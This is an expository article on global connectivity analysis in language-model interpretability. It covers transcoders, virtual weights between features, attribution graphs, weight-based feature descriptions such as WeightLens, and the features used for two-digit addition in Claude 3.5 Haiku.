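# Findings and null results from global connectivity analysis of language model features

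## Features, transcoders and the fixed weights between features

Global connectivity analysis studies a language model through the connections between its internal concepts that stay the same whatever text the model processes. It is part of mechanistic interpretability, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour. An analyst first trains a transcoder, an auxiliary network that re-expresses part of the model as a large set of features. Features are units that are inactive most of the time and often match a concept a person can name. Multiplying the transcoder's weights together then gives one number for each pair of features in different layers, which measures how strongly the earlier feature pushes the later one up or down. Researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude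 models, and elsewhere hoped to read a model's general algorithms from the resulting graph. They have had some success in narrow areas such as two-digit addition, but most of the other connections have proved hard to interpret.

### The residual stream

A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes that vector through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, then works on each token separately. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each computes something from it and adds the result back. If x is the vector for one token as it enters a layer, the layer does this:

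x′ = x + attention(x, earlier tokens)

x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

At any depth, the vector equals the token's original embedding plus everything the earlier layers have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this sum the residual stream and treats it as a communication channel, since it does no processing of its own and all the layers exchange information through it. A component "reads" from the stream when it multiplies the vector by its input weights and "writes" to the stream when it adds its output. After the last layer, a matrix converts the vector into a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next.

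An attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel. Each head has an attention pattern, which depends on the text and sets how much the current token draws on each earlier one. It also has an OV matrix, a linear map that is the same for every text and determines what information the head moves from those tokens to the current one. An MLP multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number to get the activations of its neurons, and multiplies those activations by a second matrix.

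### Why single neurons mix concepts

Some neurons in a language model respond to one recognisable thing, but many respond to several unrelated things, a property known as polysemanticity. This makes it difficult to use neurons as the units for explaining what the model computes. The leading explanation for polysemanticity is superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons or dimensions by giving them nearly perpendicular directions. Each neuron then helps represent many concepts, each of which is spread over many neurons.

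*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) produced the effect in small networks trained on artificial data. One network was trained to compress five quantities into two dimensions and then recover them. When all five were usually present, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each was usually absent, it began to store more of them, in directions that overlapped. Five directions spaced evenly in a plane are 72 degrees apart, so a quantity at full strength also registers at about 0.31 along each of its two neighbours. A nonlinear function with a negative offset can remove small false signals like these, and if the quantities rarely occur together, the remaining errors add little to the network's loss.

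The residual stream is at least as crowded as the neurons. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues (2021) calculate that halfway up a 50-layer model, the layers below hold 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Those neurons must pass their results through the stream to an equal number of neurons above.

Researchers still dispute how badly neurons mix concepts. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) examined 13 openly available transcoders and found that many of their features are close copies of single neurons. These copies are a minority of each transcoder's features but account for roughly half or more of feature activity in the later layers of most of the models. Neurons are about as interpretable as transcoder features at their strongest activations, but noticeably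 less interpretable across their whole range. Superposition therefore remains a good reason to look beyond neurons, though a weaker one in late layers than researchers had assumed.

### Transcoders

A transcoder is a substitute for an MLP. It takes the same input and learns to produce the same output, but it has far more hidden units, and training pushes nearly all of them to zero on any given token. Those hidden units are the features. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, who developed the method for circuit analysis, write it in two steps:

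activations = ReLU(E x + b)

output = D × activations + c

Here b and c are constant offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each feature has an encoder vector, which is a row of the matrix E, and a decoder vector, which is a column of D. The inner product of the encoder vector with the residual stream determines how active the feature is. The feature adds its decoder vector, scaled by this activation, to the transcoder's output. Training minimises the squared difference between the transcoder's output and the MLP's output, plus a penalty on the total activation that keeps most features inactive.

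Dunefsky and his co-authors compared transcoders with sparse autoencoders, an older kind of dictionary, on one layer of Pythia-410M, a small open model. They shuffled together 50 random features from each and rated them without knowing which tool each came from. They judged 41 of the 50 transcoder features interpretable, against 38 of the 50 from the autoencoder. The features were about equally interpretable, so the case for transcoders rests on how they handle the MLP's nonlinearity. A sparse autoencoder re-expresses a model's activations at one point and leaves the MLP untouched. Tracing how a feature before the MLP affects a feature after it therefore means going through thousands of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, and the answer changes with the input. A transcoder replaces that nonlinear step, so the path along the residual stream from one transcoder feature to a later one involves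 only addition.

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, described a variant called the cross-layer transcoder (CLT), in which a feature reads at one layer but has a separate decoder vector for the MLP output of that layer and of every later one. The design was meant to avoid duplicate features. Models often compute something once and then carry or amplify it over many layers, and an ordinary transcoder at each layer learns a new copy of the same feature. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, give the example of a prompt asking for the country of Copenhagen by analogy with Zagreb and Croatia. Ordinary transcoders produced a chain of seven steps made up entirely of Copenhagen features, which the CLT collapsed into features at layer 1.

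Their CLTs also use JumpReLU in place of the plain ReLU. JumpReLU passes a number through unchanged if it exceeds the feature's threshold and otherwise returns zero, so weak matches leave the feature off. The reconstructed MLP output at a layer is the sum of what all active features at that layer and earlier layers write to it.

A replacement model uses the CLT's reconstruction in place of every MLP and keeps the original model's attention. Anthropic built replacement models for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, and 18L, a small 18-layer research model. The largest CLT for 18L had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token and a reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The one for Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token and an error of 21.7%. On text where 18L predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence, its replacement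 model agreed on the most likely token half the time. Outside Anthropic, *CLT-Forge* (2026), a software library for training CLTs, reports that its CLTs for the open models GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B explain roughly 70 to 80% of the variance in what they reconstruct.

Treating features as the nodes of a graph carries two risks. A CLT can match an MLP's output by a different mechanism, and Ameisen and colleagues concede that collapsing the Copenhagen chain may hide steps that the original model takes. The features also depend partly on the random start of training. One of Shabalin and Piotrowski's transcoders had about 32,000 features, but only about 9,800 had a close match in a second run from a different random start. About 7,600 of those were copies of neurons. Many of a graph's remaining nodes could therefore differ if someone retrained the transcoder.

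### The virtual weight

In a simple layered network, the influence of one neuron on a neuron in the next layer is the weight between them. Transformer layers have no such direct weights between them, because everything passes through the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues (2021) pointed out that multiplying the output weights of one layer by the input weights of a later layer recovers implicit weights, which they called virtual weights. The same calculation gives virtual weights between features.

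Take a source feature s in layer m and a target feature t in a later layer n. Write a(s) for the source's activation on the current token, d(s, k) for the decoder vector with which the source contributes to the MLP output of layer k, and e(t) for the target's encoder vector. The target's pre-activation, the number that JumpReLU compares with the threshold, is the inner product of e(t) with the residual stream at layer n. In the replacement model that stream is a sum of the token's embedding, the outputs of attention, and the reconstructed MLP outputs of the layers below n. Each reconstructed output is in turn a sum of decoder vectors multiplied by activations. Since the inner product of a vector with a sum equals the sum of the separate inner products, the part that the source writes directly comes out as:

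a(s) × [d(s, m) + d(s, m+1) + … + d(s, n−1)] · e(t)

The activation changes from token to token. Everything to its right consists of trained weights, which no input can alter, and this is the virtual weight:

V(s, t) = [d(s, m) + d(s, m+1) + … + d(s, n−1)] · e(t)

The sum stops at layer n−1 because the target reads the stream before its own layer's MLP writes to it. With ordinary transcoders, the source has only one decoder vector, so the formula reduces to the one Dunefsky and colleagues had derived, which multiplies that vector by a single encoder vector. Most transformers also rescale the stream before each layer reads it, which multiplies everything a target receives on a given token by a common factor. The formula leaves out this factor.

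Suppose, for illustration, that the residual stream had only three dimensions, with the source in layer 1 and the target in layer 4. Let the source's decoder vectors be these:

- for layer 1: (1, 0, 2)
- for layer 2: (0.5, −1, 0)
- for layer 3: (0.5, 0, 1)

They add up to (2, −1, 3). If the target's encoder vector is (0.5, 1, 1), the virtual weight is 2 × 0.5 + (−1) × 1 + 3 × 1 = 3.

Suppose the target's threshold is 5. On a prompt where the source has an activation of 2, it contributes 2 × 3 = 6 to the target's pre-activation. If all other inputs together contribute −0.5, the total is 5.5, which is above the threshold, so the target is active at 5.5. On another prompt the virtual weight is still 3, but the source's activation is only 0.5, so it contributes 1.5. With the same −0.5 from the other inputs, the total is 1, and the target stays at zero.

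The virtual weight would be 3 even if the two features were never active on the same token. A different target with the encoder vector (1, 2, 1) also has a virtual weight of 2 − 2 + 3 = 3 from the same source, whether or not the two concepts are related. Accidental weights like this are common because millions of features share the same space. Researchers call the useless ones interference weights. One remedy, called TWERA, rescales each virtual weight by how strongly its two features are active together.

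### Three routes from one feature to another

On a real prompt a source can influence a target in more ways than the formula covers. Ameisen and colleagues distinguish three routes:

- *Through the residual stream alone.* The source writes to the stream and the target reads the result at the same token. The contribution is the source's activation times the virtual weight.
- *Through attention.* A head picks up what the source wrote, transforms it with its OV matrix and adds it to the stream, often at a later token, where the target reads it. The matrices on this route are fixed too, but the prompt's attention pattern scales their effect, and a signal can pass through several heads in succession.
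- *Through other features.* The source helps to activate an intermediate feature, which then acts on the target. Whether anything gets through depends on whether the intermediate feature clears its own threshold on that prompt.

The virtual weight describes only the first of these. The omission is large because only attention moves information between tokens, so no virtual weight can represent an effect that starts at one token and ends at another. For example, if a passage mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", the model has to fetch the name from the earlier position to continue with "Sally", and the virtual weights don't represent this step.

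### The global graph and the attribution graph

The global graph has every feature as a node and the virtual weights as its edges. With 10 million features, there are tens of trillions of pairs. An attribution graph, by contrast, covers a single prompt. To build it, researchers run the prompt through the model, fix the attention patterns and rescaling factors at the values they took, and add correction terms for whatever the transcoder failed to reconstruct. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) explains that the corrected model behaves exactly like the original, but only on that prompt. The nodes are the prompt's tokens, the features active on it, the correction terms and the candidate outputs. An edge is the source's activation times its total direct effect on the target, through the residual stream and the fixed attention patterns. Effects through other features appear as paths of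 several edges. An attribution graph thus includes the interactions between tokens that virtual weights leave out, but it does not explain why the model attended to particular tokens, and it is less general. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026), which maps attention heads and neurons rather than features, also distinguishes a map made from weights, which covers every channel the weights permit, from an attribution graph, which covers the channels one prompt uses.

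Dunefsky and colleagues illustrate the limits of studying a single prompt with the example of a feature that detects Polish surnames. An experiment on one input might show that this feature helps activate a later feature, but not whether English surnames would also help activate it, or whether the Polish-surname feature could be active on other inputs without doing so. Averaging over many prompts partly addresses this, but *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026), which applies CLTs to image models, notes that tracing influences over a whole dataset takes a lot of computation. Virtual weights can be computed without any data once the transcoder has been trained.

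*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, a later note from Anthropic's interpretability group, describes the larger ambition as reading a network "the way we read a computer program". *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) describes it as moving from explaining a model's behaviour on one example to reasoning about the model more broadly. Ameisen and colleagues call finding "globally interpretable units connected by interpretable edges which are globally valid" the North Star of circuit research, and say their own attribution graphs fall short because each is valid only locally. Virtual weights are fixed by construction, and Ameisen and colleagues hoped to assemble them into a "connectome", a wiring diagram of the general algorithms at work across many inputs. They add that these would be the algorithms of the replacement model, and not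 necessarily those of the language model it imitates.

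## Reading single features from their weights

The simplest way to use the global graph is to choose one feature and look at its strongest connections. If an analyst can tell what the features feeding into it detect, they can guess what the chosen feature detects. Dunefsky and colleagues introduced this procedure for transcoders in 2024, using GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers, numbered 0 to 11.

The procedure depends on virtual weights being the same for every prompt. The usual estimate of how much one feature influences another multiplies the first feature's activation by a gradient, the rate at which the second feature changes with the first. When an MLP lies between the two features, both the activation and the gradient change with the prompt, so the estimate has no fixed part.

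Dunefsky and colleagues derived two related quantities from the weights. One, which they call a de-embedding, is the inner product of a feature's encoder vector with the embedding of each token in the vocabulary. It ranks tokens by how strongly each would activate the feature directly. For one layer 0 feature the top tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggested a detector of Polish and similar surnames. The other quantity extends virtual weights to attention. For a source s, a target t and a head with OV matrix W, it is:

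V(s, t, head) = e(t) · W d(s)

### Interpreting features without seeing their texts

Researchers usually interpret a feature by reading the texts on which it is most active, but after reading them they may notice only the connections that fit those texts. Dunefsky and colleagues therefore chose nine features at random from the layer 8 transcoder and tried to interpret each one without seeing any text. They could use any quantity that doesn't depend on the prompt, as well as activations and attributions computed on prompts that strongly activated the feature. For seven of the nine, they also ruled out prompt-specific information about layer 0 features, because most of those features respond to single tokens and so nearly reveal the text. They checked the text only after settling on a hypothesis.

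On one prompt, for example, feature 355 received its strongest contributions from the current token from two layer 0 features whose de-embeddings were all variants of the semicolon. A layer 6 feature also contributed, and its largest fixed connections came from the same two features. Attention brought in signals from three features on earlier tokens: one for years such as 1973, one for opening parentheses, and one in layer 6 that the researchers could not yet name. The strongest fixed connections into this last feature came from a detector of Eastern European surnames and a detector of English surnames. The researchers therefore guessed that feature 355 detects semicolons in academic citations. Its top examples confirmed this, and included "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)".

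The researchers counted five of their nine readings as successes, two as mostly successful and two as failures. The successes included a feature for the word "All", one for phrases like "said in an interview", and one that the researchers had predicted would be largely uninterpretable apart from some activity on Cyrillic text. A reading therefore counted as a success if it correctly predicted what the texts would look like, even if the researchers didn't understand the feature.

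The researchers' mistakes were mostly about how broad a feature was. They thought one feature detected "biology" as a subject of study, but it also covered chemistry, psychology and economics. Another seemed to detect phrases like "with a total estimated", because its connections led to features for "estimated", "total" and "revenue". Many of its strongest examples matched, but the weaker ones were quite different. That feature depended heavily on earlier tokens, and the researchers generally found connections through attention harder to interpret.

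One near miss has a different cause. The researchers expected a feature for past-tense synonyms of "to catch" but found one that responds only to forms of "caught", mainly the participle. Its activation was 19.97 on "He was caught" and 0.81 on "He caught the ball". When they replaced all the earlier MLPs with transcoders, the values became 16.45 and 9.00. The transcoders therefore missed much of this distinction, so reading their weights could not have fully recovered it.

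Nine cases are also too few to estimate a success rate precisely. Seven full or partial successes give a 95% confidence interval of about 40% to 97%. The researchers used activations and attributions from real prompts alongside the weights throughout, so the result doesn't show how well they would have done with the weights alone.

### Comparing years

Dunefsky and colleagues relied more on fixed connections in their study of the "greater-than" task. Given "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", GPT-2 small tends to continue with a number above 37. Earlier research on neurons had found that the layer 10 MLP is important for this. The team ran 100 prompts, one for each two-digit ending of the first year, and selected the layer 10 features whose activations varied most. On those prompts, these features received their main input from layer 0 features for two-digit numbers, through head 1 of layer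 9.

They then ranked all layer 0 features by their fixed connection to the layer 10 features through that head, without using the prompts. Features for two-digit numbers again ranked near the top. Only 100 of the more than 50,000 tokens in the model's vocabulary are two-digit numbers, so this is unlikely to be chance. The result is good evidence that the fixed connections reflect something the model does, although the researchers already knew from the prompts which head to look through.

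Multiplying such a feature's decoder vector by the matrix that produces the logits also gives the feature's effect on the logit of each possible year. The three features that varied most promoted years after the input years that activated them most strongly and suppressed years before them. Dunefsky and colleagues suggested that the layer 10 MLP approximates the comparison with a small set of such features, each covering a range of years.

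To test how compact this description was, they kept only the k features that varied most, set the others to zero, and did the same with neurons. The score was the probability the model gave to later years minus the probability it gave to the rest. With fewer than 24 units, features did better than neurons. Adding the 24th feature sharply lowered the score, apparently because that feature promoted all years about equally. A handful of features recovered most of the original model's performance, while reaching the same level took many more neurons. Even the full transcoder fell short of the original model.

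*Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, gives a messier picture of the same task in the same model. Goodfire's researchers trained a CLT with 589,824 features and built an attribution graph for a single prompt, "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". They took the 16 features with the most influence on each of the ten most likely outputs and hand-picked the ones that were especially clear or interesting. They then varied the first year across about 100 prompts to see when each feature was active and which years it promoted.

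Some of the features did look like parts of a comparison, but many were narrow or odd:

- One was active only when the first year ended in 11, and it promoted years around 11.
- One was active for endings from 6 to 14 and promoted years from about 10 to 30.
- One promoted late years, especially those above 60, almost regardless of the first year.
- One favoured small numbers, the opposite of what the task requires, yet ranked 14th of 137 features by influence.
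- One promoted even years after odd ones. In ordinary text it was most active just before the second half of a contrast, as in "pros and cons".

Goodfire's researchers were puzzled that a feature whose top examples suggested a comparison could promote 62 after an input of 90. Their formula partly explains this. A feature's effect on an output year is its activation multiplied by a fixed number for that year. Changing the first year can therefore make the feature more or less active, but it cannot change which years the feature promotes most. This means no single feature can perform the comparison for every input. Different features must be active for different first years, which agrees with Dunefsky and colleagues' account.

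One study's results may be cleaner because the two studies selected features differently. Dunefsky and colleagues chose features that varied across 100 prompts, which favours features that respond to the year. Goodfire chose features that were influential on one prompt, and its researchers acknowledged that combining several prompts might have removed some distractors. The studies also used different transcoders. In a 2025 review of circuit tracing by researchers from five organisations, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues say that Goodfire's features are narrow probably because transcoders are trained to be sparse.

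Shabalin and Piotrowski give another example of how much the choice of transcoder can matter. On a prompt where the model predicts "red", they found that the relevant features from Gemma Scope, a set of openly available transcoders, were close copies of neurons. One of their own transcoders gave several features whose top examples were all the word "red". An analyst could reasonably explain the graph from either transcoder without learning which was closer to the model's own computation.

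### Brackets and names

Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, also developed transcoders for GPT-2 small. They call the fixed connections "edge invariance" and infer from this that if a source that strongly drives a target is active on a new input, the target will probably be active too, unless something else suppresses it.

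The clearest example is a layer 1 feature that is active inside square brackets, and more strongly inside nested ones. On the string "0 0 [1 1 1 [2] 3] 4", a layer 0 feature for the opening bracket supplied 104.1% of its activation at the "1" tokens, 102.6% at "2" and 314.2% at "3". The figures can exceed 100% because other inputs, chiefly a feature for the closing bracket, subtract from the total. The figure is highest at "3" because one bracket has already closed by then. On average, 83.8% of the contribution passed through a single attention head, which attends to brackets whatever the current token is. Because this attention pattern is so regular, the fixed connections approximate a general rule in which opening brackets raise the feature's activation and closing brackets lower it.

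The paper's title uses "global" in a different sense, for circuits that run from the input tokens to the output on a single prompt. Ge and colleagues traced how the model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bag to" with "Mary", and then swapped the first two names. The model gave the same answer and used the same attention heads, but the important features were different. When "Mary" came after "and", a feature marked the name as the second member of a pair, and later features used that mark to retrieve it. A different feature marked "Mary" as a likely main topic of the text when the name came first. Tracing only one version would have missed the other mechanism, and Ge and colleagues accept that their analysis may not carry over to other inputs.

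### Describing features automatically

All of these readings took an expert's time, and a transcoder has thousands of features in every layer. Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, automated the procedure with a method called WeightLens. It produces a description without a dataset of example texts and without a second language model to summarise them. It works through the layers in order, and for each feature it takes three steps:

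1. Compare the encoder vector with every token embedding, as in a de-embedding, and keep the tokens whose scores are extreme outliers. The cut-off is 4 standard deviations above the mean for GPT-2 and 4.5 for the other models. The same comparison on the output side gives the tokens that the feature promotes.
2. Compute the virtual weights from all features in earlier layers, keep those more than 3 standard deviations above the mean, and add the tokens that already describe those earlier features to the list of candidates.
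3. Run each candidate token through the model by itself and discard it if the feature stays inactive.

The method assumes that a fixed connection is meaningful only if it is far stronger than the others. This assumption often fails, so the last step is a check. For example, one of the strongest connections into a feature for plant-dwelling insects in layer 21 of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, came from a feature for questions and FAQ pages. Without the check, such errors would also spread to later features, whose descriptions are based on those of earlier ones.

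Golimblevskaia and colleagues compared the results with two sets of descriptions that language models had written after reading a feature's most activating texts. One set came from Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring features, and the other from a method called MaxAct*. An automated judge scored about 250 features per layer on four measures from 0 to 1. Averaging the scores they report for ten layers of Gemma-2-2B gives:

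| Measure | WeightLens | Neuronpedia | MaxAct* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity: new texts written from the description activate the feature | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Responsiveness: the feature is more active on matching texts than on others | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Purity: the feature is active only on matching texts | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Faithfulness: changing the feature changes the output as described | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

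WeightLens descriptions were more precise but less complete. If a description lists the token "receptor", a text containing "receptor" will usually activate the feature, which raises clarity. The feature may also respond to patterns that no single token can trigger, which lowers purity. All three methods scored near zero on faithfulness. Golimblevskaia and colleagues attribute this to redundancy in the model, since changing one transcoder feature rarely affects the output much.

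These results cover only features that respond to particular tokens regardless of context, because WeightLens gives no input description for other features. Fixed weights suit these context-independent features because virtual weights cover only signals that stay at the current token. Golimblevskaia and colleagues built a companion method, CircuitLens, for features that depend on earlier words, and it again relies on example texts.

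### The "all" feature in layer 20

An example from *Circuit Insights* shows why it helps to follow a feature's connections to other features as well as to tokens. Feature 8684 in layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B is active on variants of the word "all". But the tokens that best match its encoder vector are "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", which are unrelated to "all" and don't activate the feature. An analyst who relied on de-embeddings would have dismissed the feature as noise or described it wrongly.

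The virtual weights are more informative. One of the strongest connections into the feature comes from a layer 18 feature that happens to have the same number. The tokens that best match the layer 18 feature are "All", "all" and "ALL", and these do activate it. So the later feature largely responds to the earlier one, which detects the word directly.

Golimblevskaia and colleagues checked this explanation against an attribution graph for the prompt "The team completed all". The embedding of "all" contributed 60.67 to the layer 18 feature, and the next largest contribution was 8.39, from a layer 0 feature. The layer 18 feature then contributed 8.03 to the layer 20 feature. Both connections between features (layer 0 to 18 and layer 18 to 20) had also stood out in the weights.

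In the attribution graph for this prompt, the largest contribution to the layer 20 feature, at 8.91, came from the embedding of "all" itself, which the weights had not suggested. This may be because edges in an attribution graph include paths through attention, which a de-embedding leaves out. The description of the feature based on its weights was still correct.

The "All" feature that Dunefsky and colleagues interpreted blind in GPT-2 had a similar structure. Its main input was a layer 7 feature, whose strongest fixed connection led back to a layer 0 feature for the same word. The pattern therefore occurs in at least two models, though both examples involve a feature that responds to a single word.

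### How many features can be read this way

WeightLens found validated token descriptions for 58.8% of features in GPT-2, 32.7% in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4% in Llama-3.2-1B. In Gemma and Llama, the share was highest in the early layers and fell in the middle. Layer 12 of Gemma was the hardest to interpret because most of its features respond only to very specific contexts. The share partly recovered in later layers, where many features link a word to its usual continuation, such as "apologize" to "for". The features that WeightLens could not describe also had worse descriptions on Neuronpedia, which are based on example texts.

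Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, reached a similar figure with a different method. They tested whether the ten tokens that each sparse autoencoder feature promotes most belong together, judging by spelling, meaning and how sharply the feature favours them. About 24% of features in Gemma-2-2B and 26% in Gemma-2-9B passed, with more in the first and last layers than in the middle. They then switched off 100 passing features in each layer they tested in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, each on the prompt that activated it most. In 88 to 100% of pairs, this changed the logit of the feature's top token more than switching off a comparable feature that had failed the test. The weights therefore predicted effects on the output. The exact pass rates are less informative, because Liu and Deng chose the thresholds using the median scores in one layer of each model.

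These surveys measure how many features have a simple relation to tokens, but a reader of the global graph needs to know what proportion of the strong connections between features matter when the model runs. The citation, greater-than and "all" examples establish that some strong fixed connections match what the model does on real prompts, but they can't be used to estimate that proportion because they were hand-picked. Dunefsky and colleagues knew which head to examine in the greater-than task, Goodfire's researchers described the features they found clearest, and *Circuit Insights* presents the layer 20 feature as an illustration. An estimate would require testing a random sample of strong connections.

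The validation step in WeightLens comes closest to such a test, but it checks tokens rather than connections. For example, a layer 3 feature in Gemma-2-2B is active on Python code that uses the plotting library matplotlib. It has a strong, plausible connection from a layer 2 feature for words like "plots" and "plotted". But those words do not activate the layer 3 feature on their own, so WeightLens discarded them and kept only "receptor", an unrelated token that does activate it. Golimblevskaia and colleagues concluded that they could not determine from the weights alone whether the connection to "plots" was meaningful.

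## Two-digit addition: features and connections across 10,000 problems

Researchers can test more than a few hand-picked connections when a task is small enough that they can run the model on every possible input. Adding two numbers below 100 is one such task, because there are only 10,000 problems and each has one right answer. Ameisen and colleagues studied it in March 2025, and their graph of addition features remains the clearest example of a global graph that people could read.

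### The 10,000 prompts

The team ran every prompt of the form "calc: a+b=", with a and b each from 0 to 99, through both Haiku and 18L. They added the prefix "calc:" because 18L adds much better with it. Haiku doesn't need the prefix, but the team kept it to compare the two models. Most of what they describe comes from Haiku, whose features show clearer patterns.

Their way of looking at features came from *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024), which plotted the activity of single neurons in four open models against the two numbers in a problem. Many of the plots had simple shapes. For instance, one neuron in Llama3-8B was active on subtraction problems with answers between 150 and 180, and it raised the logits of numbers in that range. The researchers called rules like this heuristics. An automatic procedure matched 91% of the most important neurons for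 each operation to at least one kind of heuristic. The researchers concluded that the models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", in which many separate rules each raise the logits of some plausible answers, and together they raise the right answer's logit the most.

Ameisen and colleagues applied the same idea to CLT features, with three kinds of plot:

- An *operand plot* is a grid of 100 by 100 squares, one for each problem. It shows how active the feature is on the "=" token of that problem.
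- An *output weight plot* shows how strongly the feature directly promotes or suppresses each number as the next token. The published plots cover 0 to 99, but the team worked with 0 to 999, which helps to tell a feature for "95" from one for "ends in 95".
- An *embedding weight plot* shows how strongly the embedding of each number activates the feature directly. It is a de-embedding limited to number tokens.

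The operand plot makes addition unusually easy to study because it shows a feature's activation on all 10,000 problems. It describes the feature completely for these prompts, but doesn't show what the feature does in other kinds of text.

To build the global graph, the team kept only features active on at least 10 of the 10,000 prompts and computed the virtual weights between them. They published an interactive version for 18L with 2,931 features, about 0.03% of the 10 million in 18L's largest CLT. Using this subset reduces the number of feature pairs from tens of trillions to about 4 million.

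The cut-off of 10 would also exclude any feature for a single memorised sum, such as 36+59, because it would be active on only one or two of the prompts. The graph is therefore suited to finding rules that cover many problems, but it can't show how much the models also rely on memorised answers.

### Three main types of feature

Most of the features that influence the answer belong to three types, which an operand plot makes easy to tell apart.

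| Type | When the feature is active | Shape on the operand plot | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operand feature | One number meets a condition | Horizontal or vertical stripes | A number ending in 9 |
| Lookup-table feature | Each number meets its own condition | Separate points or patches, often in a regular grid | One number ending in 6 and the other in 9 |
| Sum feature | The total meets a condition | Diagonal stripes | A total ending in 5 |

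The shapes follow from the layout of the grid. A feature that depends only on the second number forms straight stripes across the plot, because changing the first number makes no difference. Problems with the same total lie on a diagonal, because raising one number by 1 and lowering the other by 1 leaves the total unchanged. A feature for totals ending in 5 therefore has 20 thin diagonals, for 5, 15, 25 and so on up to 195. A lookup-table feature is active only where a stripe for one number crosses a stripe for the other. For example, the 100 problems in which the first number ends in 6 and the second in 9 appear as dots spaced ten squares apart.

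Some operand features are active on the numbers themselves and represent properties such as the last digit. Others are active on "=", after attention has moved that information there. Ameisen and colleagues call these "add function" features because they represent an instruction such as "add something ending in 9". Some "add function" features are active if either number meets a condition, so their plots have both horizontal and vertical stripes.

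Features of the same type differ in precision. Some depend on the exact last digit, and some on an exact range, such as one 2 or 10 numbers wide. Others depend on a fuzzy range, from 2 to 50 numbers wide. On the operand plot, a fuzzy lookup-table feature appears as a single smeared patch, and a fuzzy sum feature appears as a single broad diagonal band.

The features also differ in whether their condition repeats. A feature for totals near 92 covers one part of the number line. A feature for totals ending in 5 repeats every 10, and one for totals ending in 95 repeats every 100, so on these prompts it covers 95 and 195. The team found a few features that repeat every 2, 5, 25 or 50.

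Some features don't fit this scheme. Several are active on the "=" of most prompts, so they do little to distinguish one problem from another. Others depend on how a number is written, such as whether it starts with 51. One promotes "simple" numbers, which include small numbers, multiples of 100 and a few others such as 360. Hybrid features mix the patterns of the main types. The team reports that the hybrids and the features for written patterns have less influence on the answer. They assigned all of these labels by hand.

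### Why a lookup step is necessary

Ameisen and colleagues use what they call the parallelogram constraint to give a short proof that a sum feature can't take its input straight from the two numbers.

Take a feature on "=" and suppose that its only inputs are features on the first number and features on the second. Each input depends on one number alone. If attention moves the two sets of inputs in the same way on every problem, the feature's pre-activation is a sum of separate parts:

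p(a, b) = f(a) + g(b) + c

Here f(a) is everything the first number contributes, g(b) is everything the second contributes, and c is a constant. The functions f and g can be as complicated as you like. Suppose the feature is meant to detect totals of exactly 5, so it has to be active on both 1+4 and 2+3.

1. The two pre-activations are p(1, 4) = f(1) + g(4) + c and p(2, 3) = f(2) + g(3) + c.
2. Together they come to f(1) + f(2) + g(3) + g(4) + 2c.
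3. Swap the second numbers to get the problems 1+3 and 2+4. Their pre-activations are f(1) + g(3) + c and f(2) + g(4) + c, which come to the same total.
4. So p(1, 4) + p(2, 3) = p(1, 3) + p(2, 4).
5. If the feature is active on 1+4 and 2+3, both terms on the left exceed its threshold, and the left side is more than twice the threshold. The right side is equally large, so at least one of its two terms must exceed the threshold as well.

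The feature is therefore also active on 1+3 or 2+4, which total 4 and 6, so it doesn't detect totals of exactly 5. For the same reason, a one-step feature can't detect exactly the totals ending in 5, since a feature that is active on 6+9 and 7+8 must also be active on 6+8 or 7+9.

The simplest choice is f(a) = a and g(b) = b, which makes the pre-activation the total, a + b. A single threshold can then separate large totals from small ones, but it can't pick out a value in the middle. For example, a threshold of 4.5 lets through 1+4 and 2+3 and blocks 1+3, but it also lets through 2+4 and every larger total.

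An extra layer of features solves the problem. Suppose one lookup-table feature has a threshold of 1.5 and receives an input of 1 if the first number is 1 and another input of 1 if the second number is 4. On 1+4 it receives 2 and is active. On 1+3 it receives 1 and stays at zero. A second lookup-table feature does the same for 2 and 3. A sum feature that takes positive input from both is active on 1+4 and 2+3 and inactive on 1+3 and 2+4. The equation in step 4 no longer applies to the sum feature, because its inputs have passed through a threshold and can't be split into a part for each number.

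The lookup-table features themselves satisfy the constraint. For example, swapping the second numbers in 36+59 and 46+19 gives 36+19 and 46+59. In both new problems, the first number ends in 6 and the second ends in 9, so a 6+9 feature should still be active.

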